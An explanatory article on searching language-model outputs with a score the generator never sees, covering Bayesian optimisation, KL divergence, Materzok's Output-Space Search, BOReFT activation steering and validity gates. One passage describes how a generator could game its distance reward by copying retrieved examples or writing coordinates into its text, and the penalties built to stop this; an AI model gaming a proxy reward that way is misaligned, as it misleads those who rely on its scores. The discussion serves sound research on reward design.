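# Searching a language model's outputs for a high score it is never shown, and why this can still over-optimise

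## The generator, the evaluator and the search loop: who sees the score

Black-box optimisation is the search for a design that scores well when the searcher can measure scores but has no formula for them. *Training Diffusion Language Models for Black-Box Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem as finding x* = arg max f(x), where x is a design and f is an unknown function. In its example, x is a DNA sequence that should bind tightly to a particular protein. Large language models have become a common source of designs because they can write programs, prompts and molecules in quantity. Usually the model is shown how its earlier attempts scored. In one variant, a separate program adjusts a few numerical settings, scores whatever the model writes and keeps the best, without passing the model any information about the score.

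*Output-Space Search* (Materzok, 2026) describes a system of this kind. A small language model with 1.7 billion parameters writes short Python functions. Each function returns a 16-by-16 board of dead and live cells, written as sixteen strings of dots and hashes. A scoring program runs the board forward under three rules from the family of Conway's Game of Life, on two sizes of grid, and computes a score between 0 and 1 from statistics such as how many cells flip at each step and how varied the small patches of the board are. The model's prompt contains three coordinates, which specify where its program should land on a map of possible programs, and a few example programs from that map. A search program picks the coordinates, collects several of the model's programs, reads their scores, and picks again.

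The language model is the *generator*, which produces candidate outputs. The *evaluator* gives each candidate a score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two words for AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions. AlphaEvolve's evaluator is deterministic code that the user typically writes. In other systems, the evaluator may be a trained model or a person. The *outer loop* is the search procedure outside the generator. It chooses settings, reads scores, and decides what to try next and what to keep. A *withheld objective* is a score that reaches the outer loop but never the generator, either in training or in the prompt.

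The *proxy score* is the number the loop maximises, and the *intended goal* is whatever that number is meant to measure. Sometimes they are nearly the same. Georgiev and colleagues describe searching for a graph on fifty vertices with as many edges as possible and no triangles or cycles of length four. A score that counts edges and penalises the forbidden shapes is very close to that goal. Materzok's score is a weighted sum of five statistics, with 30% of the weight on activity and 5% on the balance of live and dead cells. Materzok uses it as a test objective and names no purpose behind it, so nobody can say how far the proxy departs from a goal in that experiment. Where a goal does exist, the proxy becomes a worse measure of it once people optimise against it, which is known as Goodhart's law.

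### Three meanings of "held-out"

Researchers use "held-out", "withheld" and "hidden" for three arrangements that have little to do with one another.

- **Hidden from the generator.** The model that writes the candidates never receives the score. This is the withheld objective.
- **Hidden from the outer loop.** Some test items play no part in choosing between candidates, and the experimenter looks at them only after the search has ended. These form an *audit set*. The items that the loop does use for choosing form the *selection set*.
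- **Hidden from everyone.** The intended goal itself may be out of reach of any measurement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, set up their model this way: a "gold" reward encodes what people really prefer, nobody ever observes it, and a proxy fitted to a limited number of pairwise comparisons takes its place.

One system can contain more than one of these. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that improves the prompts of other AI systems, using training questions split into two parts. A language model reads scores and error messages from the first part and rewrites the prompt. The program uses scores on the second part to choose which prompts to develop further and which one to return, so these scores are available to the search loop but hidden from the rewriting model. Only a separate set of test questions,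 kept out of the whole process, is an audit set.

In Materzok's system only the first arrangement holds. The generator's training reward has terms for producing a valid program, landing near the requested point and correctly reporting where the program landed, but none for the board score. The outer loop scores every valid program, keeps the best one from each batch and uses its score to choose the next request. Materzok reports the best values of that same score as results, without checking them on an audit set. The score is therefore "withheld" only from the generator, since the loop could not search without it.

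Although the model is never shown the score, the score can still influence the text in its prompts a little. In some of Materzok's runs, the library of example programs grew during the search. A loop that keeps returning to high-scoring regions will tend to add examples from those regions, and later prompts can then include them.

### Where the score goes

The common ways of optimising a language model's outputs differ in how far back the score travels.

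| Method | Where the score goes | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | The selection step | Which output survives |
| Search over a control interface | The outer loop | Which output survives, and the next setting |
| Prompt optimisers, evolutionary program search | The outer loop and the proposing model's prompt | Also the text from which the model works |
| Reinforcement learning | The training algorithm | The model's weights |

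Best-of-n is the simplest search loop. The generator writes n outputs from the same prompt, the evaluator scores them all, and the loop returns the highest-scoring one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also calls it rejection sampling or reranking. The generator never sees the scores, so it would write the same n outputs without the evaluator.

A *control interface* is a small set of numbers that the loop adjusts to steer the generator, so that it can influence what is generated as well as select from the results. Materzok's three coordinates are one example. *BOReFT* (Agarwal, Angell and colleagues, 2026) describes another, which feeds the numbers directly into the model's internal activations and keeps its weights frozen. The loop picks a point in a low-dimensional space, the model decodes a word or a molecule from it, an external function scores the result, and the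 loop picks another point. When the search ends, the loop returns the best-scoring sequence it has found. The steering space is learned from target sequences paired with descriptions, without any scores, so the objective enters only when the search begins. Both systems can therefore take on a new objective without retraining the model.

Prompt optimisers return the score to the model as text. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, which keeps a list of past solutions and their scores, sorted from worst to best, and prompts a language model to write a better one. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) prints such a prompt for school arithmetic problems. It lists candidate opening sentences for an answer, including "The answer is" with a score of 51 and "Let's solve the problem" with 72.

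OPRO also shows that a problem can be called "black-box" when the model sees the scores but not the formula behind them. In one test, Yang and colleagues had models fit a straight line by proposing pairs of coefficients. The prompt left out the formula for the error but listed the best twenty pairs so far with their error values. Those values were enough for a model to keep moving in the direction that reduced the error. When the error had fallen from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of three models to propose (8, 4).

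In GEPA, the model that rewrites the prompt receives the current prompt, a record of what the system did with it, the score, and text such as compiler errors or the items of a marking scheme that the answer failed. AlphaEvolve works similarly with code. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample prompt that shows an image classifier to be improved with its accuracy, 0.862, below an earlier version with 0.796. The paper contrasts this with AlphaEvolve's predecessor FunSearch, which gave its model little besides previous solutions. Even without the numbers, a model still receives information about the score if the loop shows it mainly the better-scoring programs. Google Cloud now offers AlphaEvolve as a service, and its *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* describes three components, including a "prompt sampler" that selects and formats what the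 models read.

It is apparently hard to choose how much information to send back to the proposing model. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) found that the best number of past examples to show the model varied from task to task. The paper also cites a survey in which only 9% of AI agent systems used any automated optimisation.

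A language model can receive feedback from an evaluator it does not control. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) tests some variants in which the model organises the search itself but has no control over the evaluator, the budget counter or the audit trail, which protects the scores from interference. One of these variants uses GEPA's method, so the model still receives evaluator feedback at each revision.

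Reinforcement learning gives the score the most influence over the generator. A training algorithm treats the score as a reward and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Sun and colleagues do this for design problems, with a reward equal to the improvement of a new design over the best one in the prompt. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) distinguishes two well-known systems by whether they train on the target problem: AlphaEvolve does not, whereas TTT-Discover adapts the model's weights to it. The generator's exposure also depends on which score is used as the reward. Materzok's generator was trained with reinforcement learning too, but it was rewarded for hitting coordinates, so only the outer loop uses the board score.

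### How Bayesian optimisation picks the next setting

Materzok uses Bayesian optimisation as the outer loop, as do Agarwal and colleagues. It suits problems where each measurement takes a lot of time or resources. In *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, Frazier (2018) puts its typical limits at about twenty adjustable parameters and a few hundred measurements, with no information about the score's slope. A statistical model predicts the score at settings not yet tried, and a rule uses those predictions to choose which settings to try next.

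The statistical model, or *surrogate*, is nearly always a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown scores at any finite list of settings as a draw from a multivariate normal distribution. A function called the kernel sets the correlation between the scores at two settings, which is close to 1 for neighbours and falls towards 0 with distance. Once the loop has measured some scores, Bayes' rule gives a predicted mean and standard deviation for the score at every other setting. The standard deviation is the surrogate's uncertainty. Without measurement noise, it is zero at settings the loop has already tried and grows with distance from them.

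With a single measurement the formulas are short. Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation assumed before any data, y the measured score, and ρ the correlation between the measured setting and a new one. The prediction at the new setting is

μ = m + ρ(y − m), σ = s√(1 − ρ²).

The rule for choosing is the *acquisition function*, and the commonest is *expected improvement*. For each setting it asks by how much a measurement there would beat the best score so far, counting zero if it falls short, and takes the average over the surrogate's prediction. Write Δ for μ minus the best score so far. Then

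EI = Δ·Φ(Δ/σ) + σ·φ(Δ/σ),

where φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and Φ the area under it to the left of a point.

This example of one step uses invented numbers on roughly the scale of Materzok's scores. Before it has any data, the surrogate predicts a score of 0.350 with a standard deviation of 0.020. The loop measures one program, which scores 0.380, and then compares three new settings.

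| New setting | ρ | Predicted mean μ | Uncertainty σ | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the first | 0.9 | 0.377 | 0.0087 | 0.0022 |
| Further off | 0.7 | 0.371 | 0.0143 | 0.0023 |
| Far away | 0.3 | 0.359 | 0.0191 | 0.0013 |

For the middle row, Δ is 0.371 − 0.380 = −0.009 and Δ/σ is −0.63. The formula gives −0.009 × 0.264 + 0.0143 × 0.327, or about 0.0023. That is the largest of the three, so the loop requests this setting next. If the new program scores 0.386, the loop adds the result to its record and refits the surrogate, and later candidates must beat 0.386.

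The close setting has the better odds of beating 0.380, about 37% against 26%, but it loses because its likely gains are so small. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) presents accounting for the size of the gain as the advantage of expected improvement over the simpler rule of maximising the probability of any improvement. *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025) lists several of the many other rules, including upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling.

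With a language model, the same setting yields a different output each time. Agarwal and colleagues prove that each score is then an unbiased but noisy estimate of the average score at that setting. The surrogate therefore learns average scores, while the search returns the single best output it has found.

The surrogate is easy to confuse with the proxy score, but it is only an estimate of that score, so it is one step further from the intended goal. Sun and colleagues point out that surrogates predict badly far from their data, which is a serious weakness when the loop must work from a fixed set of old measurements. If the loop can call the evaluator, the next measurement reveals such an error, though that trial is wasted. More measurements with the same evaluator will not reveal faults in the evaluator itself.

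### KL divergence: how far the outputs have moved

*Optimisation pressure* is how far selection has moved the outputs from what the generator would produce unselected. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In words: draw outputs from the new distribution, ask for each one how many times likelier it is there than under the original distribution, take the logarithm, and average. For a new distribution P and an original Q,

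D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)].

The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a generator writes a working program half the time, and the evaluator can tell working programs from broken ones. Best-of-2 returns a broken program only if both draws are broken, so the share of working programs rises from 50% to 75%. The generator is unchanged, but generation and selection together have a new output distribution, whose KL divergence from the original is 0.75 × log 1.5 + 0.25 × log 0.5, or about 0.13 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) analyses this combined procedure as a policy whose KL divergence from the original model has an upper bound.

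Aouad and colleagues use the same quantity to limit optimisation pressure. Their optimiser maximises the expected proxy score over all policies whose average divergence from the original model is at most K. With a control interface, the divergence has to include both the change that the dial settings make to the generator's outputs and the further change from selecting among those outputs.

KL divergence measures how much selection changes the distribution of outputs, not whether they improve. If the evaluator in the example had a bug and preferred the broken programs, best-of-2 would return a broken program 75% of the time, and the divergence would still be 0.13 nats.

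## Building a control interface with a few dimensions

Bayesian optimisation works best with about twenty adjustable numbers or fewer. A language model's output may be hundreds of tokens (word fragments) long, and text has no built-in numbers to adjust, so a control interface has to supply them. Nearby settings should also give similar outputs with similar scores, because otherwise the surrogate can't use the scores of settings already tried to predict those of new ones.

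Materzok's Output-Space Search builds a map of possible outputs outside the model and trains the model to produce outputs at requested points on it, whereas BOReFT works on the model's internal activations. Both methods derive from chemistry research that predates today's language models.

### From molecular design to language models

Gómez-Bombarelli, Wei and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Chemical Design Using a Data-Driven Continuous Representation of Molecules*, trained two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder, on 250,000 drug-like molecules. The encoder compressed each molecule, written as a line of text in a notation called SMILES, into 196 numbers, and the decoder turned the numbers back into text. A Gaussian process fitted to 2,000 molecules then used the 196 numbers to predict a score that rewarded drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. The search moved through the space of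 these numbers, called the *latent space*, and decoded the promising points.

A decoder only learns to handle points where the encoder has put molecules. Between them lie what Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues call "dead areas", which decode to strings that describe no molecule. To reduce these, they used a variational autoencoder. It adds random noise to every encoding during training, so that the decoder has to handle the area around each point, and a penalty discourages empty regions. This only partly helped. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design* (2017) describes the molecules that the optimiser selected as lying in "dead regions", far from anything in the training data, which is where a search that gives credit for uncertainty tends to end up.

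*InstructZero* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to instructions for language models. A Bayesian optimiser adjusts ten numbers, and a fixed random matrix expands them into a "soft prompt", a few artificial tokens made of arbitrary vectors instead of words. An open model, Vicuna, takes the soft prompt with five worked examples of a task and writes an instruction. ChatGPT follows that instruction on twenty validation questions. The share of correct answers goes back to the optimiser, and neither model's weights change.

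A random matrix roughly preserves distances, so neighbouring settings give neighbouring soft prompts. But the ten directions need not correspond to useful differences between instructions. Chen and colleagues compensate by making the kernel treat two settings as similar if the resulting instructions led ChatGPT to give similar answers.

InstructZero did well on its own benchmark but badly elsewhere. *Searching for Optimal Solutions with LLMs via Bayesian Optimization* (Agarwal, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a word-guessing game, where it found the hidden word in 4% of problems, compared with 14% for repeatedly sampling guesses. The paper's own system, BOPRO, searches a space of embeddings. An *embedding* is a long list of numbers that an encoder computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The optimiser proposes a point in this space. BOPRO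 has no decoder to turn that point into text, so it finds the earlier solutions with the closest embeddings, puts them in the prompt, and has a language model write a new solution.

The BOPRO paper illustrates this with a search for the word "wordsmith". A loop that always shows the model its best guesses would show it "word" and "sentence". BOPRO might show it "lock" and "metal" instead, which could lead the model to "locksmith" and then to "wordsmith". The prompt does not need to contain scores, and Agarwal and colleagues found that leaving them out modestly improved results.

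Output-Space Search steers with retrieved examples in much the same way, but it searches a far smaller space and uses a model trained to respond to those examples.

### Output-Space Search: drawing the map

Materzok builds the map before training the generator, using a library of 188 varied, valid Python functions for the Game of Life task. An encoder that other researchers had trained on code converts each function, with its comments removed, into an embedding E(x). The encoder stays frozen, so a given program always gets the same embedding.

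A linear projection cuts the embedding down to three coordinates:

z(x) = Uᵀ(E(x) − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding of the library. U is a matrix with three columns, each a unit vector at right angles to the other two. Subtracting μ puts the average program at the origin, and multiplying by Uᵀ measures how far a program lies from that average along each direction. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers and a program's embedding differed from μ by (0.3, −0.1, 0.2). Its coordinate along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) would be 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.10.

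Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the library's embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Keeping three of these directions defines a three-dimensional slice through the embedding space, within which the axes can be rotated freely. Varimax, a method from factor analysis, rotates them until each axis depends heavily on a few of the underlying components and very little on the rest. This makes the axes easier to interpret without changing the distances between programs.

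Materzok fitted the map to 188 special-purpose programs rather than a large public collection of code, having found that maps fitted to general code used their axes for differences that the board task makes irrelevant or forbids. The number of dimensions was partly a preference, because although Materzok compared maps with three to eight dimensions on how faithfully they kept the embeddings and their neighbourhoods, the comparison penalised maps for having more than three.

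A second map covers stories. Materzok fixed its first axis in advance to point from the average story in public fiction collections towards a set of stories in the default style of Qwen3, the model family Materzok trains. To test the axis, Materzok used Slop-Score, an automatic measure of stock AI phrasing that counts overused words, overused three-word phrases and constructions of the form "not X, but Y". Across about 7,000 stories, Slop-Score correlated at 0.57 with the requested position on the first axis, but at only −0.04 and −0.11 with the stories' actual positions on the other two. The first axis therefore tracks a recognisable property of the text. No axis on the code map has a comparable check.

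### Training the generator to land where asked

The *requested target*, z*, is the point set by the outer loop. The *realised coordinates*, z(x), are the coordinates the encoder assigns to the output. A language model can't interpret a target such as (0.5, 0.2, 0.2) by itself, since the numbers come from a separate encoder and the axes are largely arbitrary. The prompt therefore includes three programs from the library with their stored coordinates. Two are the closest to the target, and the third, included as a contrast, is the closest to the opposite point, here (−0.5, −0.2, −0.2). The task instructions and the numeric target follow. The model replies with brief reasoning, a program, and its own estimate of the program's coordinates. Only the program goes through the encoder.

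Materzok then trains the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes seven outputs for each request, and the training algorithm makes the better ones in the group more likely and the worse ones less likely. The reward for an output is

R = R_format(3 + 3R_dist + 1.5R_hon)

R_format acts as a *validity gate*. It is 1 if the reply has the right layout and the function runs and returns a proper board. Otherwise it is 0, and the whole reward is zero.

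R_dist rewards accuracy and grows as the realised coordinates approach the target. R_hon rewards honest self-reporting and grows as the model's estimate approaches the realised coordinates. A program that misses the target can still earn R_hon if the model reported its coordinates correctly. The constant 3 is the base reward for a valid output, so training favours working code even when the target is out of reach.

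Over each phase of 1,500 updates, Materzok lowers an exponent in the distance term from 1.5 to 0.8, which concentrates the reward around the target. Story requests begin with one axis and add the others in later phases. Code requests use all three axes from the start, but two warm-up phases have the model predict the coordinates of library programs and suggest which features of the code affect each coordinate. Many targets lie in the sparse outer parts of the map, some beyond the 99th percentile of the reference outputs.

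The distance reward is a proxy, and a model could earn it without learning to steer. The easiest way would be to copy the nearest example, which is already close to the target. In the code task, Materzok gives zero reward to any output that nearly duplicates a retrieved example. Another shortcut would be to write the coordinates into the text, which might shift its embedding. If a scan finds any mention of the map or its axes, the output loses both the distance and the honesty credit but keeps the base reward. Very short outputs also get less credit.

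During a search, Materzok records the best score from each batch at the realised coordinates of the program that achieved it, not at the requested point. Otherwise the surrogate would be fitted to scores placed in the wrong part of the map. BOPRO similarly records scores at the embeddings of its solutions. In Materzok's comparison, searches went better when scores were recorded this way.

### How accurately it lands

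Materzok tested the trained models on 7,000 sampled requests for code and 7,000 for stories. A request counted as a success if the output was within 0.05 of the target on all three axes. The code model succeeded on 66.7% of requests and the story model on 6.6%.

| | First axis | Second axis | Third axis | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, share within 0.05 | 0.804 | 0.787 | 0.780 | 0.667 |
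| Stories, share within 0.05 | 0.364 | 0.326 | 0.471 | 0.066 |

If errors on the three code axes were independent, only about 49% of requests would succeed on all three (0.804 × 0.787 × 0.780 ≈ 0.49). The actual share is much higher, so a program that misses on one axis tends to miss on the others too. This suggests that some requests are hard to meet. Materzok's plots support this. The requests cover a wide rectangle, but the realised coordinates fill a smaller, uneven part of it, and some combinations almost never occur.

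The tight tolerance makes the figures for stories look poor. The median error on a single axis was between 0.05 and 0.08, while three sample stories that Materzok prints to show low, middle and high positions on the first axis are at 0.21, 0.36 and 0.52. This is accurate enough to place stories in clearly different regions, which is how Materzok uses the story map, but too coarse for a search that depends on small steps. Materzok reports no such search for stories.

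Part of the gap may come from the example libraries. The code library grew during training as the model added its own valid programs, so the nearest examples moved closer to each target, while the story library stayed fixed. A short function with a rigid output format can also presumably drift less than a story of several hundred words.

### The examples carry the control

The prompt contains a numeric target and examples chosen to match it. To separate their effects, Materzok kept the trained code model and its final library fixed and changed only the prompt, using a separate set of 1,000 targets.

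| Prompt | Success in one attempt | Best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric target and matching examples | 0.664 | 0.716 |
| Matching examples, target hidden | 0.658 | 0.717 |
| Examples shuffled, without near or opposite labels | 0.315 | 0.343 |
| Mismatched examples | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| No examples | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Hiding the target made no detectable difference. With 1,000 requests, chance alone moves a figure like 0.66 by about 0.015, more than twice the gap between the first two rows. The numeric target was useless without the examples, and most requests then produced no valid program. Success also roughly halved when labels did not distinguish the near examples from the opposite one.

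So for code, the three numbers work mainly as a lookup key. The outer loop sends a point to the retrieval system, which finds programs near it, and the model writes a variation on them. The model may still make some use of numbers, because each example comes with its own coordinates, and those of two close neighbours show roughly where the target is. Materzok did not run the ablation on stories. The experiment also does not show how much accuracy reinforcement learning adds beyond what an untrained model would get from the examples alone. Accuracy improved over training, but the library was growing at the same time. Materzok acknowledges that isolating the effect of retrieval would take a fuller ablation.

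Much of the control comes from the examples, so their content carries over into the outputs. When Materzok requested extreme positions on the second and third story axes, the model occasionally wrote very negative or graphic text. The nearest library stories there can be like this too, and no term in the reward discourages it. Materzok withheld the story data and training code for safety reasons.

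### BOReFT: steering from inside the model

BOReFT steers a language model by editing its internal state instead of its prompt. At every token position, the model holds a long vector of numbers, called an *activation*, which each layer updates in turn. Agarwal and colleagues edit one of these vectors, the output of the first layer at a marker token near the start of the prompt. The later layers then run as usual, and the model outputs a word or a molecule.

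The form of the edit comes from *ReFT* (2024), which introduced it as a cheap way of adapting a model to a new task without changing its weights:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The original activation h has d numbers. R is a matrix with r rows, each of length one and at right angles to the rest, where r is much smaller than d. The product Rh gives r readings of the activation, one along each row. Wh + b gives the readings that the edit aims for. The bracket is the difference between the two, and Rᵀ writes it back into the activation. Because the rows are at right angles and of length one, RRᵀ is the identity matrix, and therefore

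Rh′ = Rh + (Wh + b − Rh) = Wh + b.

The edit sets the r readings to the desired values and leaves the part of h at right angles to the rows of R unchanged. For example, suppose h = (2, 5), R = (1, 0), W = (0.5, 0) and b = 3. The desired reading is 0.5 × 2 + 3 = 4, so the edit changes h to h′ = (4, 5).

ReFT trains R, W and b together for one task. Agarwal and colleagues share R and W across all outputs and let b vary. They call b a *code*, and the outer loop searches over it. Raising one entry of b by 1 moves the activation one unit along the matching row of R, so a code halfway between two others gives an activation halfway between theirs. The resulting text may not be halfway in meaning between the texts those two codes produce, because the later layers are not linear.

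The code has 64 entries, far fewer than the model's full activation but three times the limit that Frazier gives for Bayesian optimisation. For ordinary steering, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) treats the same type of edit with only four rows as a competitive baseline. Reaching thousands of different words probably takes more rows than making a single change in behaviour. When Agarwal and colleagues varied the number of rows, 64 gave the most exact matches in the word game, although there was a marked dip at 32.

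### What the three loss terms do

The matrices R and W start with no connection to words or molecules. To create one, Agarwal and colleagues use pairs of a target output and a description of it. They have 3,072 English words with definitions written by Claude Opus 5, and 1,024 molecules with descriptions from a chemistry dataset. A frozen encoder embeds each pair, and a small trainable network converts the embedding into a mean and a spread for each entry of the code. One network serves every target, which encourages words with related meanings to get neighbouring codes. Training draws a random code from that range, applies the edit, and adjusts R, W and the small network to reduce

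L = L_rec + βL_prior + λL_distill

The *reconstruction* term, L_rec, is low when the edited model gives the target word or molecule a high probability. It links each known output to a code.

The *prior* term, L_prior, is the KL divergence between each target's distribution of codes and a shared bell curve centred on zero. It keeps the codes close together, like the penalty in a variational autoencoder. The weight β is 1 for words and 0.001 for molecules.

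The *self-distillation* term, L_distill, compares the edited model with a teacher, which is the same frozen model without the edit but with the target's description in its prompt. Given the definition of "locksmith", for example, the teacher would assign probabilities to suitable words. The edited model is trained to match those probabilities from the code alone, so that the code produces a family of related outputs instead of one memorised word.

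An ablation in the word-guessing game supports this. Without self-distillation, the search found hidden words from the training set as often as before, in 6 of 15 runs, but its successes on new words fell from 8 of 15 to 3 of 15. Removing the variational part of the training reduced total successes the most, from 14 of 30 to 3 of 30. With only ten hidden words and three runs each, the ranking of the components is less certain than the finding that each one helped.

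Agarwal and colleagues also prove that reconstruction alone does not guarantee anything about new outputs. They construct a smooth decoder that reliably reproduces every training target at its own code but has no code that reliably produces any of a chosen set of other outputs. The proof concerns a broader class of decoders than real language models, so it rules out a guarantee but does not imply that BOReFT will fail.

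### The bounding box and its limits

After training, each target has a mean code with 64 entries. For each entry, Agarwal and colleagues take the smallest and largest values among those means. The 64 intervals form a box, and the outer loop may try any code inside it.

Even a slightly larger box makes the search much less successful. Agarwal and colleagues extended the box by a tenth of the codes' standard deviation at both ends of every dimension, which multiplied its volume by about 471,000. The search then found its hidden word in 7 of 30 runs instead of 14. When they extended the box by half a standard deviation, no run found the word, and about 85% of the search's proposals repeated earlier ones.

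The cause is the number of dimensions. Stretching each of 64 sides by an average of only about 23% increases the volume 471,000-fold, since 1.23 to the power of 64 is several hundred thousand. In a three-dimensional map like Materzok's, the same stretch would less than double the volume. Most of the added space lies away from any training code, and the decoder outputs the same few words there. This resembles the dead areas of the molecular latent space, except that the outputs are repetitive instead of invalid.

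The box also limits what any search within it can find. Let f* be the best score that any output could get, F(b) the average score of the outputs at code b, and F* the highest such average in the box. Then the shortfall at b splits into two parts:

f* − F(b) = (f* − F*) + (F* − F(b))

Agarwal and colleagues call the first part the representational gap and the second the search gap. More trials can close only the search gap, because the representational gap depends on the model, the number of rows and the training data, and is fixed once the space has been built. Output-Space Search has a similar limit, since searching cannot reach parts of its map where the generator never produces outputs.

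One test of how much the space contains beyond its training targets used points around halfway between pairs of training words. It measured how far the average embedding of the outputs was from the matching blend of the two words' embeddings. The median distance was 0.338. A system that always returned the nearer word would score 0.365, so the codes do blend meanings, but their outputs are only slightly closer to the blend than a lookup table's would be. The success on new words is stronger evidence that the space contains more than its training targets.

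In the molecule experiments, but not in the word game, information about the objective reached BOReFT in two indirect ways. The search prompt names the property, for instance "The task is to optimize for DRD2 binding", but contains no scores. Agarwal and colleagues had also used the scoring models to filter the training molecules, keeping those at or below the 90th percentile of activity. This made the task harder by removing strong candidates.

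### External coordinates or internal codes

| | Output-Space Search | BOReFT |
|---|---|---|
| What the numbers specify | Where the output should land on an external map | How to edit one activation |
| How many numbers | 3 | 64 |
| How they reach the generator | Through retrieved examples and a request in the prompt | Directly, at one token |
| The generator | A policy trained with reinforcement learning | A frozen model |
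| Precision | The output lands near the target or misses it | The edit is exact, but its effect on the output is not |

External coordinates describe the output. Any valid board program has a position on Materzok's map, regardless of what wrote it, so the outer loop can detect when a program misses its target and record the score at the program's actual position. A BOReFT code instead describes an edit. The outer loop can apply the edit exactly, but it has to decode and score an output to find the edit's effect, and the surrogate has to predict the effects of untried codes.

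The designs also differ in what they require for training and use. Materzok's generator needs thousands of training requests per phase, with seven outputs for each, but afterwards it takes ordinary prompts and samples normally. BOReFT trains only the edit and a small network, but every query requires access to the model's activations, so it can't be used with models available only through a company's interface. Materzok also argues that internal controls may shift when a model changes, whereas an external map stays the same. However, the map depends on the encoder and the library, and a new kind of task requires a new map.

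Both designs rely on nearby settings having similar scores, which is doubtful for code. BOPRO worked well for words and molecules but did worse than a simpler method on programs. Agarwal and colleagues traced this to the embeddings. Two Python programs that differ by a single inequality sign can behave quite differently, but an encoder gives them almost identical embeddings. Materzok's three coordinates come from a similar kind of encoder, and the high board scores occur in small pockets of the map instead of rising smoothly towards a peak. In BOReFT's word game, similar words get similar scores by design, because the score is itself a similarity between embeddings. Agarwal and colleagues say they assume this smoothness for molecules.

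## When the outputs stay valid

A search makes no progress on outputs that its evaluator cannot score, such as a program that crashes before returning a board, or a string of chemical notation that describes no molecule because a bracket is unclosed. An output is *valid* if it passes the validity gate, the pass-or-fail check that comes before scoring. *Generalists vs. Specialists* (Chen, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) builds the same idea into the optimisation problem, which is to maximise f(x) over a feasible set containing only some of the possible sequences.

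Feasible sequences can be a tiny fraction of all possible sequences. *Closed-Form Test Functions for Biophysical Sequence Optimization Algorithms* (2024) models feasibility for proteins with a table of which amino acids may follow which. Suppose each of the twenty amino acids rules out two of the twenty as its successor. A random sequence of 100 amino acids then avoids every forbidden pair with probability 0.9⁹⁹, or about 1 in 34,000. A laboratory that ordered random sequences would learn almost nothing about the objective, because it could hardly ever make one to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that even a minor violation of a constraint such as solubility can make a protein impossible to produce or test.

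An output that passes the gate can still be uninteresting, useless for the intended goal, or unsafe. Materzok's gate accepts a board with no live cells, on which nothing will ever happen. Methane is a valid molecule but far too light to be a drug, and a coherent story can be graphic. A valid output can also earn a high score through a flaw in the evaluator. A gate detects these problems only if someone has built in a check for them.

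### A gate on every output

In Output-Space Search, a reply from the code model must pass several checks. A parser looks for the required fields and for numbers in the self-reported coordinates. The system then extracts the function, screens its syntax tree, runs it in a restricted environment and checks that the result is a correctly formatted board. A reply that fails any check earns zero reward during training, and the outer loop discards it during a search.

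Because the loop discards failures, every program it scores is valid, however unreliable the generator. The share of replies it discards is more informative. In Materzok's accuracy tests that share was small, with 6,860 of 7,000 code replies (98.0%) and 6,946 of 7,000 stories (99.2%) usable. Materzok measures search budgets in valid, scored programs, which is reasonable at these rates. If the generator failed nine times in ten, that measure would leave out most of the replies it produced.

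BOReFT gives an invalid molecule string a score of zero instead of discarding it. It adds that zero to the surrogate's data, which should steer later requests elsewhere, but the signal is weak. Agarwal and colleagues trained on molecules whose predicted activity was at most 0.029 for one target protein and 0.04 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. An invalid string therefore gets nearly the same score as an ordinary molecule that doesn't bind.

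A gate can also act while the model is still writing. *BriConstrain* (2026) tests this on models that assemble brick structures one part at a time, attaching each new part to a "parent" already in place. Without constraints, only 30.9% of one model's structures were free of collisions. Rejection sampling redraws any placement that fails a test, but this may never help if the model has picked a parent with no room for the new part. The paper's method removes impossible placements before the model chooses, which raised the collision-free share to 90.8%. It left 0.5% of parts invalid, compared with 2.7% for rejection sampling with eight tries.

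This works because software can test a half-finished structure for collisions. No similar test can show whether a half-written Python function will eventually return a proper board, so Materzok's gate can only check finished functions.

### Examples show the model what a valid output looks like

Materzok also measured validity in the prompt ablation that showed how much control depends on the examples. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one valid program in five attempts.

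| Prompt | Requests with a valid program |
|---|---|
| Numeric target and matching examples | 98.6% |
| Matching examples, target hidden | 98.6% |
| Examples shuffled, without near or opposite labels | 97.3% |
| Mismatched examples | 96.0% |
| No examples | 35.3% |

Mismatched examples nearly eliminated control, but almost as many requests produced a working program as with matched examples. This is probably because any program in the library shows the model what a valid function looks like, while only one close to the requested target shows it how to reach that target.

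Outputs can therefore stay valid when the control interface fails, so a high validity rate is no evidence that the interface works. Someone who monitored only the gate would not notice that the outputs were far from the requested targets. To detect the failure, they would have to compare those targets with the realised coordinates.

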